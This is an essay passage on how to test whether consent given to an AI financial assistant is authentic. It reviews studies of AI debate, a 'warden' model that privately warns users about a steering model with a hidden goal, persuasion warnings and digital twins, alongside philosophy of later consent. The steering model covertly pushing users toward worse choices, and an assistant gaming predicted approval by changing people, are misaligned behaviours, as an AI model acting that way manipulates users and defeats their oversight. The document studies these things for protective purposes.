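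In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who may know much less than either system decides which answer is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues explain in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) that the proposal assumes it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

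Even if this assumption holds, a rival adviser would help Maria less than it would help someone whose adviser lies. Her assistant told her nothing false, so the rival would have no lie to refute. It would have to remind her of the flat she has been saving for, or tell her how the assistant chose when to speak to her.

Experiments with human judges suggest that hearing two sides helps people get facts right. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether a claim about the disease was true, talked with one or two AI advisers, and judged it again. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with two advisers arguing opposite sides, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single adviser arguing a randomly assigned side. The advantage of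 debate was clear among people with mainstream views, but among the sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on technical subjects unfamiliar to most of them, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after. The 16-point gain somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group started unusually low, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and some of its gain could have come from people simply guessing again. It finished about 9 points ahead of the single-adviser group. Earlier experiments had mixed results. For instance, short debates did not help judges answer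 hard reading questions unless the debaters could see a text that the judges could not.

The questions in these studies all had right answers. Whether Maria should hand over her savings depends partly on what she wants, which fact-checking can't settle. Her decision also depends on her beliefs about fees, risks and the assistant itself. The studies give some reason to think that a two-sided discussion would make those beliefs more accurate, but they don't show that it would bring her decision closer to her values.

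### A private warning during the conversation

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions instead of beliefs, and its rival adviser had a narrower job than a debater. This adviser, called a "warden", is a second language model that reads a conversation as it happens. After each message from the first model, the warden either sends the user a private note about possible manipulation or sends nothing. It cannot see the first model's private reasoning or block its messages, and the user can ignore the notes.

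The researchers recruited 120 people online, with an average age of about 30, and gave each person four decisions to make in random order. For two of them, the participant talked to a model with a hidden goal (the "steering model").

For the other two, she talked to a benign assistant that honestly helped with the same task. The conversations lasted 9 to 11 turns. Some participants had a warden throughout and others never had one. The warden was a weaker model than the one it watched.

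People made the choice the model was steering them towards in 65.4 per cent of cases without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one. With a warden, participants who had benign assistants also made the choice that suited the task less often, by 8.6 percentage points on average.

| Decision | What the steering model wanted | Fall in its success with a warden | What happened with a benign assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
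| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not statistically significant) | The warden often mistook talk of trade-offs for steering |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Access to the whole home directory | 39 points | People usually offered narrower access instead of refusing |
| Choosing a plan to pitch to a board | A bold plan with a probably worse payoff | 38 points | More people chose the better plan |
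| Investing in one of three simulated funds | A worse fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points | Some people became more concerned about the worst case |

The request for file access most resembles ordinary consent, because the participant lets another party use something that belongs to her. It also shows that a warning need not lead to outright refusal. Someone building a website can upload two pictures instead of opening a folder, which may suit her better than a yes or no. Maria could let the assistant move a small part of her savings, or require it to ask each time. A test that recorded only whether she kept or withdrew her consent would miss these options.

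The hiring result is less encouraging. When unopposed, the steering model was about as successful in the hiring task as in the others, but the warden had more trouble warning people about it. Choosing between candidates involves weighing strengths and weaknesses, and a conversation that does this fairly can look much like one meant to steer the person towards a particular choice. Maria's case seems closer to the hiring task than to a request for an entire home directory, since the assistant talked about real advantages and disadvantages.

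The experiment also does not show why the warnings worked. Besides describing the first model's methods, the warden was instructed to include one concrete action in each warning, and it advised a participant facing a steering broker to stick to her calculations. She may have resisted because she now saw what the broker was doing, or because a second adviser, which participants on average trusted, told her what to do. Only in the first case would the warning clearly have helped her use her own judgement. Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that the warden's presence alone might matter too. In their simulations, warnings with explanations worked better than bare alerts, but the researchers have not yet tested this on people.

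The study's standard for a good decision also makes it hard to draw conclusions about authenticity. Participants in the investment task were told to maximise their returns, but some already wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The warden strengthened this wish by treating a benign broker's interest in average returns as suspicious. When such a person chose a safer fund, the study counted the choice as a mistake caused by the warden, even though it might have expressed her own values better than the fund the benign broker recommended.

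### What a yes is worth once a warning was available

The warden figures make it possible to estimate how much more a yes shows when the person had access to a rival. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a yes came from a benign conversation are

prior odds × (chance of a yes to a benign assistant ÷ chance of a yes to a steering model).

A "yes" here means that the person chose what her adviser favoured. Half the conversations in the experiment were benign, so the prior odds are even. The chance of a yes to the steering model was 0.654 without a warden and 0.304 with one. If *b* is the chance of a yes to a benign assistant without a warden, the chance with one is *b* − 0.086. This example assumes that *b* is 0.8 and that there are 1,000 conversations of each kind.

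| | Yes to a benign assistant | Yes to a steering model | Share of yeses from benign conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No warden** | 800 | 654 | 55% |
| **Warden** | 714 | 304 | 70% |

Having a warden nearly doubles the odds, from about 1.2:1 to about 2.3:1. The size of the increase hardly depends on the assumed value of *b*. For any *b* between 0.7 and 1, the odds are multiplied by between 1.9 and 2.

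A doubling is useful but not decisive, since 30 per cent of the yeses in the second row still come from steering models. These shares also depend on how common steering models are. If only one conversation in ten involved a steering model, such models would account for about 8 per cent of yeses without a warden and 4 to 5 per cent with one. The sample was also small. If about half the participants had a warden, each percentage rests on around 120 conversations, and the true fall in benign assistants' success could be roughly 10 points higher or lower than 8.6.

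The calculation concerns who was asking, not whether the consent was authentic. Some people would have chosen the steered option anyway. A few participants may have liked the bold plan as soon as they read about it, and their agreement was no less their own because a model also steered them towards it. The experiment had no group that decided without an AI adviser, so the number of such people is unknown. If there were any, the figure of 65.4 per cent overstates the steering model's influence.

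The meaning of the surviving agreements depends heavily on this missing baseline. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people would have picked the steered option by themselves, and neither the steering nor the warnings put them off. Steering would then account for 454 of the 654 agreements without a warden and 104 of the 304 with one, so about two-thirds of the surviving agreements would be independent of it. That share would be nearly all if 300 people would have picked the option anyway, and zero if nobody would have. The published rates are equally consistent with all three possibilities.

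### Warning everyone beforehand

A warden has to judge each conversation, and it sometimes judges wrongly. A simpler alternative is to give everyone the same warning in advance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 3,208 Americans. Participants stated their views on a political question, talked with a language model that tried to change them, and stated their views again. The question was about housing in the first experiment and about one of fifteen political topics in the second. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice explaining that language models can be set up to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

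The warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The pooled reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the model did not move people very far to begin with. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for. This more specific warning worked no better than the general one. Perhaps the model's aim soon became obvious anyway, or people who read either warning may have given less weight to everything the model said. The latter would protect them from manipulation but also lead them to discount good arguments. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warnings weakened helpful persuasion.

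If a general warning makes people less likely to agree with anyone, it will reduce authentic agreements as well as manufactured ones, much as benign assistants lost some of their success in the warden study. Agreement given after the warning is better evidence of authenticity only if the warning deters manipulated people more than others. The trials could not show this, because every participant talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and because the trials measured attitudes to housing policy rather than consent.

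### Who speaks last, and who argues better

A rival that tests an agreement somebody has already given must speak after the asker. Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments suggest that speaking second may be an advantage in itself. They had four language models debate 145 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. In one format, both debaters wrote each round's argument at the same time. In the other, the second debater read the first one's argument before replying, and so also had the last word.

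The second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the result may not apply to people. If it does, a rival who comes to Maria on the eighth day could change her mind partly because nobody replies to it. The assistant could be allowed to reply, but it would then have the last word again, and its influence is what the test is examining. Having both advisers submit written statements at the same time would avoid this problem, and a tester could vary which one Maria reads first.

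Debating skill is harder to equalise than order. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides of every question, yet OpenAI's o3 won over 70 per cent of the time, so the better debater can evidently win with either position. But skill had limits, since the judge picked the same position in about 85 per cent of its repeated judgments on a question, whichever model argued for it.

An agreement that survives a rival who argues badly is only weak evidence that the agreement is authentic. Maria's neighbour may tell her that it sounds dodgy, and she may reasonably ignore him, but we learn little from that about how she would have responded to a good objection. AI systems can already out-persuade expert humans, so an ordinary friend may often be too weak a rival. Giving in to a brilliant rival doesn't show that the original agreement was manufactured either, since such a rival might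 also talk people out of authentic agreements.

A rival that only warns may not need to be as capable as the adviser it warns about. In the warden study, a weaker model greatly reduced a stronger one's success. Noticing pressure is probably easier than winning an argument against whoever applies it. But a weaker rival is more likely to detect only crude methods, and Maria might then wrongly take its silence as a sign that the conversation was fair.

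### Rivals that share the asker's blind spots

Two advisers may disagree and still share the same assumptions. If both of Maria's advisers assume that a sensible saver wants the highest expected return, they can argue about which investments offer it without either of them mentioning the flat. Hearing both sides then doesn't test whether the highest return is what she wants.

Shared training makes this more likely. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, both debaters were copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. This helps when comparing a true claim with a false one, because neither debater is more skilled, but in a test of consent, a copy of Maria's assistant would tend to overlook the same considerations as the original. In the 2025 experiments, models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already favoured. A rival whose training inclines it to agree with the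 assistant may therefore argue against the plan less persuasively than it could, even when it is trying to win.

A second rival adviser helps less when it misses the same manufactured agreements as the first. Suppose each of two rivals misses 30 out of 100. If their mistakes are independent, only 9 get past both on average. If they always miss the same ones, all 30 do, and the second rival increases confidence in the result without catching any more of them.

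Indirect evidence suggests that variety helps. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates before giving a final answer. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent when the panels mixed different models with different assigned backgrounds, but not when all seven judges were copies of one model. The same may not be true of rival advisers. A rival from the same model family can still be useful, since the warden helped even though it and the steering model both belonged to Google's Gemini family.

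Shared interests can be worse than shared training, because they give a rival a motive to leave things out. If the company behind the assistant also supplies the rival, and earns a fee on every investment, the rival might criticise this portfolio and recommend the company's more cautious one. Maria would feel that she had heard both sides. A rival from a competing company would have a reason to criticise the assistant's fees, but that company might want her savings too. Neither rival has much to gain from telling her to leave the money where it is. So if Maria still agrees after hearing a rival, a tester should ask who would have benefited from her refusal before drawing any conclusions.

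### Two manipulators who cancel out

Druckman's finding that opposite frames reduce framing effects is about averages, so it does not show that opposing influences leave a particular person where she would have been without them.

If nobody tried to influence them, 40 of 100 hypothetical customers would hand over their savings. The assistant frightens people with stories of poverty in old age and wins over 25 who would otherwise have refused. The rival frightens people with stories of fraud and puts off 25 who would otherwise have agreed. Forty customers still agree, but half of the 100 have given an answer they would not have given on their own. As with different wordings, switches in opposite directions cancel out, so they don't show in the totals.

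Something similar can happen within one person. Maria might be torn between two fears and say yes because the fear of poverty was slightly stronger that evening. Her answer might match the one she would have given before the week began. It would still be odd to say that her answer expressed her judgement, since neither adviser helped her judge.

A defender of rival advisers can reply that courts and elections also rely on partisans, whom nobody expects to be neutral. This is a good reply when each side exposes what the other has distorted or left out. If the rival tells Maria that the stories about poverty concerned people with no pension, and that she has one, she learns something relevant to her decision and those stories influence her less. If the rival only tells a more frightening story, she is under one more pressure. She hears the same number of advisers in both cases, so the number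 can't by itself show that her agreement is more her own. A tester would have to look at what the rival said.

### When the rival produces the refusal

A rival that can talk people out of manufactured agreements can probably talk them out of authentic ones too. Rahman and colleagues' single-adviser sessions give an idea of how often this might happen. In 223 of them, the adviser argued against the participant's first answer, much as a rival would attack an agreement. Their percentages imply these numbers:

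| | Kept the first answer | Changed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First answer correct** | 69 | 71 | 140 |
| **First answer wrong** | 21 | 62 | 83 |

Surviving the adviser's attack is some evidence that a person's first answer was correct. Before the attack, 63 per cent of the answers were correct, compared with 77 per cent of the 90 that survived. But giving up an answer is very weak evidence that it was wrong, because more than half of the 133 abandoned answers had been right. Correctness isn't the same as authenticity, and the participants had perhaps never thought about these claims before, so people with long-held plans might be harder to move. Even so, a tester who treated every withdrawn agreement as manufactured could make many mistakes.

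Unsure people were particularly easy to mislead. Those whose initial confidence was below 40 out of 100 lost 40.7 per cent of their correct answers after hearing a single adviser. In debates, where a different adviser defended each answer, they lost 11.8 per cent. This is a good reason not to let Maria hear only the rival on the eighth day.

A refusal produced by a rival is also harder to undo than a yes produced by an asker. If the assistant manufactured Maria's consent, we have grounds to set it aside and ask her again. But if a rival frightens a competent patient into refusing an operation, her surgeon has to respect the refusal, even though it may express her values no better than a manufactured yes would. So a rival with bad motives or poor judgement can do lasting harm without needing anyone's permission.

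Wrongly refusing often does less harm than wrongly agreeing, which favours using rivals. If Maria turns the assistant down because of an exaggerated warning, her money stays in the bank and she can change her mind next month. Refusing does much more harm when the offer is a treatment that works only if it starts soon. How sceptical a rival ought to be therefore depends partly on how much harm a wrong refusal would do and whether the person can reconsider.

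The makers of a rival adviser could measure how many refusals it produces by trying it on agreements that nobody tried to influence. They could randomly assign people to decide alone, with a benign assistant or with a steering model, and then give half of each group the rival. The people who decided alone would provide the baseline that the warden study lacked. If the rival persuaded nearly as many of them to withdraw as it did in the steered group, its success against the steering model would mostly reflect a general ability to talk people out of agreements.

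## Does later endorsement show that the earlier consent was sound?

Someone who doubts that Maria's consent was her own could ask her a year later whether she is glad she gave it. Her approval might matter in any of three ways. It might justify the transfers the assistant made, even if her original consent was worthless. It might make that consent valid retroactively, much as an employer can ratify a contract that a clerk signed without authority. Or it might be evidence that the consent was her own when she gave it.

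If strangers pull an unconscious man from a river, his later approval may help to justify the rescue. But he gave no earlier consent, so his approval can't validate that consent or be evidence about it. Later endorsement can test whether consent was authentic only if it is evidence about that consent, and most arguments for relying on it come from a debate about justification instead.

### The parent's wager

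That debate is about paternalism, which means interfering with someone's liberty for her own good. Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), described parents who restrict a child as betting that the child will eventually see the restrictions as wise. He called this "future-oriented consent" and treated it as a limit on parental power. For adults, he relied instead on what fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own failings. But he also appealed to adults' hindsight when he suggested that a driver who refuses to wear a seat belt because it is a nuisance would admit after a serious accident that the nuisance wasn't so bad.

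*Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) bases justified paternalism in general on actual consent. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes Carter's condition that the person must explicitly consent before or after the interference, or at least be disposed to consent afterwards if asked or given a relevant piece of information. Counting a disposition makes the condition easier to meet, but it also brings Carter's view closer to hypothetical consent, because the person may never actually approve.

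Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" that consent today could give up a right infringed yesterday. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replied that consent is essentially connected to an attitude of not minding, by which he means giving up any claim to compensation. People can clearly do that after the event. Chwang did it himself when a graduate student cited his unpublished draft and asked permission afterwards.

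Being glad that something happened is different from not minding how someone brought it about. In one of Chwang's examples, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad it happened and still demand payment for the bag. Likewise, Maria may be delighted with her investments and still object to how the assistant got her to agree, so a tester would have to ask about both.

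If she has no objection to either, that may release the assistant from blame, but it doesn't show that her consent was sound, just as forgiving a debt doesn't show that the debtor paid it. Chwang's argument therefore supports the claim about justification much more than it supports the other two claims.

Even that claim has hard cases. Chwang considers a man who has sex with people who refuse him, confident that they will change their minds afterwards. Chwang answers that in sexual matters a refusal typically outweighs consent given at another time, whether earlier or later. This is plausible, but it means that later approval cannot cancel a refusal where refusals matter most. A competent patient who refuses surgery can surely claim the same protection.

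### Approval produced by the intervention

Chwang also imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes people into approving of what he has done to them. If later approval were enough to justify an act, anyone who could produce that approval could justify doing whatever he liked. The same problem arises with parents in a cult, who restrict their children and also instil the values by which those children will later approve of the restrictions. Chwang notes that ordinary parents do something similar.

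The usual fix is to discount approval that the intervention caused. Taken literally, this discounts too much. If someone drags a pedestrian back from an unsafe bridge, he might approve only because the rescue kept him alive. Chwang proposes a narrower rule. If a person held a different opinion before the brainwashing, that earlier opinion should count for more. If she had no earlier opinion, as with young children, he would discount her approval when its cause bypassed her ability to reason. The pedestrian's approval still counts because he can judge the danger for himself. But Chwang doesn't say exactly which causes are legitimate, so his rule depends on the same distinction between manipulation and fair influence that made Maria's case hard.

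A year later, Maria might approve because she trusts the assistant. That trust may come from its praise, which may have continued most evenings, and the effects of persuasion can also outlast the conversation. Or it may come from good returns on her investments. The repair discounts approval that comes from the praise but keeps approval that comes from the returns, since good results are a rational basis for trust. But good returns are almost no evidence of whose judgement she was expressing when she said yes.

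Later approval is better evidence of authentic consent when the person has a reason to regret agreeing, as some invented figures illustrate. In this example, an assistant manufactured the consent behind 100 of 1,000 agreements. In a good year, 90 per cent of users are glad they agreed, whether or not their consent was authentic, so manufactured consent still accounts for 10 per cent of the satisfied users. In a bad year, 60 per cent of those who gave authentic consent stand by it, perhaps because they had accepted the risk, but only 30 per cent of the others do. That leaves 540 authentic agreements and 30 manufactured ones, so the manufactured share falls to about 5 per cent.

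The assistant's makers could partly separate these causes by stopping the evening conversations for a randomly chosen half of users, then asking everyone about their decision before showing them their balances. A difference between the halves would show how much approval depended on continued contact. The comparison would not reveal any lasting effect of the first week, which both halves went through.

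### Psychiatric patients asked again

Psychiatry has the best-known real example of relying on later approval. The psychiatrist Alan Stone used the name "thank you" theory for the idea that patients treated against their will may be grateful once they recover. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients at two American hospitals within two days of admission and tried to interview them again about a month after discharge. Of 64 patients who had first said they did not need to be in the hospital, 33 later said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had first said they needed to be there later said they had not.

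Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues followed involuntary patients in eleven European countries and asked whether they now thought their admission had been right or wrong (*Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*). Both studies lost many patients before the second interview. The last column below shows how far the result could move if all the missing patients had disapproved or all had approved.

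| Study | Patients interviewed again | Share who approved | Possible share with missing patients included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues, patients who first saw no need for admission | 64 of about 104 | 52% | 32–70% |
| Priebe and colleagues, one month after admission | 1,809 of 2,326 | 55% | 43–65% |
| Priebe and colleagues, three months after admission | 1,613 of 2,326 | 63% | 44–74% |

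The extremes are unlikely, since the patients lost to follow-up resembled the others in most recorded characteristics. But Priebe and colleagues had initially interviewed only half of the eligible patients. Approval at three months also ranged from 46 to 86 per cent between countries, and differences in the patients' recorded characteristics did not explain this. Approval does not necessarily keep growing, either. In English hospitals outside the main European sample, it was 45 per cent after one month and 50 per cent after three. A year after admission, 40 per cent of English patients thought their detention had been justified, though researchers could interview only 396 of the 1,570 eligible.

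Patients who accept that they needed treatment are not always thankful. In Gardner and colleagues' study, patients felt just as coerced at the second interview as at the first, and no more positive about how others had treated them, so a better mood is unlikely to explain the change in their views. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports a similar gap in South Africa, where two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been admitted. Some patients in Katsakou and colleagues' (2011) study believed they had needed urgent treatment but could have received it with less coercion, a distinction that a single question about approval would not capture.

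Some stated approval may not be sincere. According to *A qualitative meta-synthesis of service users’ and carers’ experiences of assessment*, patients sometimes accepted their admission to avoid conflict or the threat of further coercion. Gardner and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by promising patients confidentiality and questioning them only after they had left hospital.

Recovery makes approval harder to interpret. The Psychiatric News article *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication* describes research on patients who had been unable to make their own treatment decisions. Among those who regained full capacity, 83 per cent said that others had made the right decisions for them, compared with 41 per cent of the 59 who had not fully regained it. Treatment may have restored patients' judgement, which would be a legitimate way to produce approval.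 But assessors may also be more likely to conclude that a patient has recovered if she agrees that she was ill. If doctors took approval as a sign of recovery and complaints as a sign of illness, nothing a patient said could count against the treatment.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, concludes that a patient's later approval doesn't cancel an earlier refusal, but may show that doctors were right not to give that refusal too much weight. This treats later approval as evidence about a refusal, but someone testing Maria's consent needs evidence about an agreement.

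### Kidney donors who would do it again

Living kidney donors are a closer comparison because they agreed to the operation. Johnson and colleagues (1999), in *Long-term follow-up of living kidney donors*, sent questionnaires to people who had donated at the University of Minnesota over more than a decade. About 60 per cent replied, of whom 4 per cent regretted donating. Donors who regretted it may have been less willing to reply to the hospital that removed their kidney, so the true figure could be higher. Hospitals also assess donors before surgery, which should exclude some of the people whose consent is most doubtful from such surveys.

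Donors whose recipient died within a year of the transplant had about three times the odds of saying that they would not donate again. Counting this regret against their consent could produce a false fail. The same could happen if Maria's investments crashed and she regretted her choice. Later endorsement could also produce a false pass. If his sister is now healthy, a reluctant brother whose family pressed him to donate may sincerely say that he would do it again.

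### Defending choices one did not make

Even a sincere endorsement backed by reasons may be a poor guide to the original decision. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. Some explained their supposed choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

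Choice blindness also occurs with moral opinions. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes a survey of 160 people in which the form secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had already rated. When they discussed their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed opinions as their own. *A Massive Experiment on Choice Blindness in Political Decisions* (Rieznik and colleagues, 2017) found the same effect in Argentina with political statements. Participants were less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the change. Unlike earlier Swedish research, the experiment did not change how people intended to vote.

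These experiments don't show that people will defend any choice. Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little, and Maria knows that she gave the assistant authority over her savings. She is more likely to be wrong about why she did. If the assistant reminds her that she wanted to take charge of her future, she may defend that reason fluently even if it wasn't why she agreed. A tester should therefore give her explanation less weight than anything she wrote about her plans before the week began. The Argentine result is a reason to record how confident she is as well, though low confidence would hardly prove manipulation.

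### Experiences that change the judge

Sometimes a person remembers her decision accurately but no longer judges it by the same values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people what they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Having a child may be one. In Paul's imaginary example, you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but they judge it by a vampire's tastes, so you cannot tell from their reports whether it would be good by your present standards.

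A woman who enters a convent may be sensible and well informed, both when she decides and ten years later, when she is glad she did. Unlike in the mad scientist's case, nobody has to bypass her reasoning. But her approval expresses the values she has now, some of which convent life may have given her, while authentic consent has to express the values she had when she agreed. So neither later approval nor later regret is enough to show whether her consent was authentic.

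Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can decide by asking whether they want to discover who they will become. Someone who enters the convent for that reason gives consent that expresses her own values, whatever she later thinks of the place.

The earlier self is sometimes the better judge, but not always. In an example Dworkin uses, Odysseus orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas when he hears the Sirens. He foresaw how his wishes would change and ruled them out in advance. Maria left no such instruction, and by the following year she may know more. If she has given up the flat because she learned that she likes living near her sister, her changed aims are no reason to distrust her, but they do make her later approval weaker evidence about her consent on the evening she said yes.

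### Predicting approval before acting

Later approval comes only after the act, and the person may die before she can give it, which would make the permissibility of the act depend on luck. Chwang answers that an intervener can rely on a reasonable expectation of approval, much as a surgeon can rely on good evidence that a patient has consented. He adds that, when acts are judged this way, the moral authority comes from the expectation and not from the consent itself. But then the argument relies on a prediction that the person would agree, not on her actual approval, and such a prediction doesn't normally replace asking her.

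Predictions of later endorsement can also be wrong. In Gardner and colleagues' study, 61 per cent of the involuntarily committed patients who at first saw no need for admission still saw none at follow-up. A doctor who justified committing one of these patients by predicting that the patient would come to agree would have been wrong more often than not. Other grounds, such as an emergency, might still have justified the admission.

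The makers of Maria's assistant could predict more accurately by asking thousands of earlier users whether they were glad they had agreed. But if training rewarded the assistant for predicted approval, it could score well either by choosing decisions that suited people or by changing people until the decisions suited them. The prediction would be equally accurate in both cases.

Maria's later verdict still has practical consequences. *Weak Paternalism* argues that if a man who is held back from an unsafe bridge condemns the interference, his objection does not make it wrong in retrospect, but it does make any further interference wrong. Likewise, if Maria objects after a year, the assistant must stop moving her money, even if its makers had confidently predicted that she would be pleased. If she approves, she can authorise the next transfer with a better idea of what she is agreeing to, but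 her approval cannot give the assistant the permission it lacked on the night of the first transfer.

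## Can a language model stand in for the person being asked?

Most of the tests so far need answers that Maria never gave. She heard the loss wording after a week of conversations, so nobody can observe how she would have answered the gain wording, or how she would have answered without the conversations. Chwang made a similar complaint about asking what patients would say if their minds worked differently. A simulated person, which researchers often call a digital twin, might supply the missing answers. It combines a language model with data about one individual to answer questions as that individual would.

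### How an audit would work

The auditor would first collect a record of Maria from before the week began, because a later one might already contain aims that the assistant had given her. The record could be a long interview, survey answers, or old messages and bank statements. He would then put it into the model's prompt or train the model further on it (fine-tuning). To check the resulting simulation, he would ask it questions that Maria has answered but that aren't in the record.

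He would then give the simulation the assistant's request framed as losses, as gains or as a table of figures, starting a fresh conversation each time. This avoids two problems with real people, who remember their first answer and cannot unlearn what they have read. He could also present the request once by itself and once after the full transcript of the week's conversations. Maria said yes after that week, so a good simulation given the transcript should usually say yes too.

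| Answer without the week's conversations | Answer with them | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Some evidence that Maria would have agreed anyway |
| No | Yes | Some evidence that the conversations changed her answer |
| Yes or no | No | The simulation gets her one known answer wrong, so it is a poor guide |

Even a change from no to yes might only reflect a good argument. Repeating the audit a thousand times would measure the model's answers more precisely, but it would not bring them any closer to Maria's.

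### Simulations built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, along with a personality test, five economic games for real money and five experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the original did, and withholds each person's answer to a question when the model has to predict it.

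| Method of predicting answers to the General Social Survey | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people do not always give the same answers when asked again, and not all of that inconsistency should count as the simulation's error. Researchers therefore often divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's accuracy on retest. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, a score of 1 then means that the simulation matches a person's first answers as well as the person's own answers do two weeks later. The best simulation in the table scores 0.92.

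Giving everyone the most common answer scores 0.75 without using any information about the individual. The best simulation covers about two-thirds of the distance between that baseline and people's own consistency. A simulation can also score above 1. If someone would say yes nine times out of ten, two of her answers will match 82 per cent of the time, while a simulation that always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time.

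The simulations did worse on the economic games, which involve sharing money and trusting strangers with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulation's predictions were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and using people's own earlier choices as predictions was off by 0.21. Giving the simulation a richer record of each person did not help. These games are closer to handing over one's savings than opinion questions are, though still not much like it.

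### Matching a group and predicting a person

Suppose that 80 of 100 customers would agree to a request. A simulation that predicts yes for everyone is correct for 80 of them but identifies none of the 20 who would refuse. A simulation that predicts yes for 80 customers picked at random gets the total right, but on average it is correct for only 68 individuals. Either might be good enough for a company that wants to forecast demand, but an auditor needs to know whether a particular customer would refuse.

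In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans. They used most of the answers to build a language-model twin of each person, then tested the twins on 17 tasks, mostly well-known experiments on judgement. The twins scored 71.7 per cent for accuracy, with partial credit for near misses. Random guessing scored 59.2 per cent and people's own answers on a retest scored 81.7 per cent, so the twins reached about 88 per cent of retest accuracy.

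Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reconstructed this evaluation and added a baseline that predicts each person's answer from the average answer of the other participants. The baseline reached 92.6 per cent of retest accuracy, and the twins reached 89.0 per cent. The baseline also beat the simulations in the paper's other three datasets.

A larger Columbia University study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), had already raised doubts. In it, 1,784 of the Twin-2K-500 participants took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Twins with the full record were 74.8 per cent accurate, compared with 74.6 per cent for twins with only demographic facts and 73.4 per cent for a model given no information about the person. The full record helped a little in telling people apart, raising the average correlation between twins' and people's answers to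 a question from about 0.15 with demographic facts alone to 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Ahn and colleagues measured how far each person's answers departed from the average. In Twin-2K-500, about 61 per cent of the variation in these departures persisted when people answered again roughly four weeks later, so most of it was not noise. Nearly all of the stable part was specific to particular questions. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do but dislike coriander. The language-model twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about predicting personality from people's writing, with GPT-4 as a partial exception.

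These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose best simulation beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points. Park and colleagues used a newer model, which may explain some of the difference, but the questions probably matter too. Their interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In Twin-2K-500, the twins recovered far more of what was personal in people's answers to ten questions about support for policies than to 29 others, although the answers to both sets were about equally distinctive. So simulations seem to work best when the record bears on the question. If Maria told an interviewer about the flat, a simulation could use that, but her record probably contains much less about whether she would let an AI assistant move money without asking.

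An auditor also cannot assume that a simulation that did well on earlier questions will do well on this request. Similarly, the estimates in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) carry over to a new target only if the simulation's errors stay stable.

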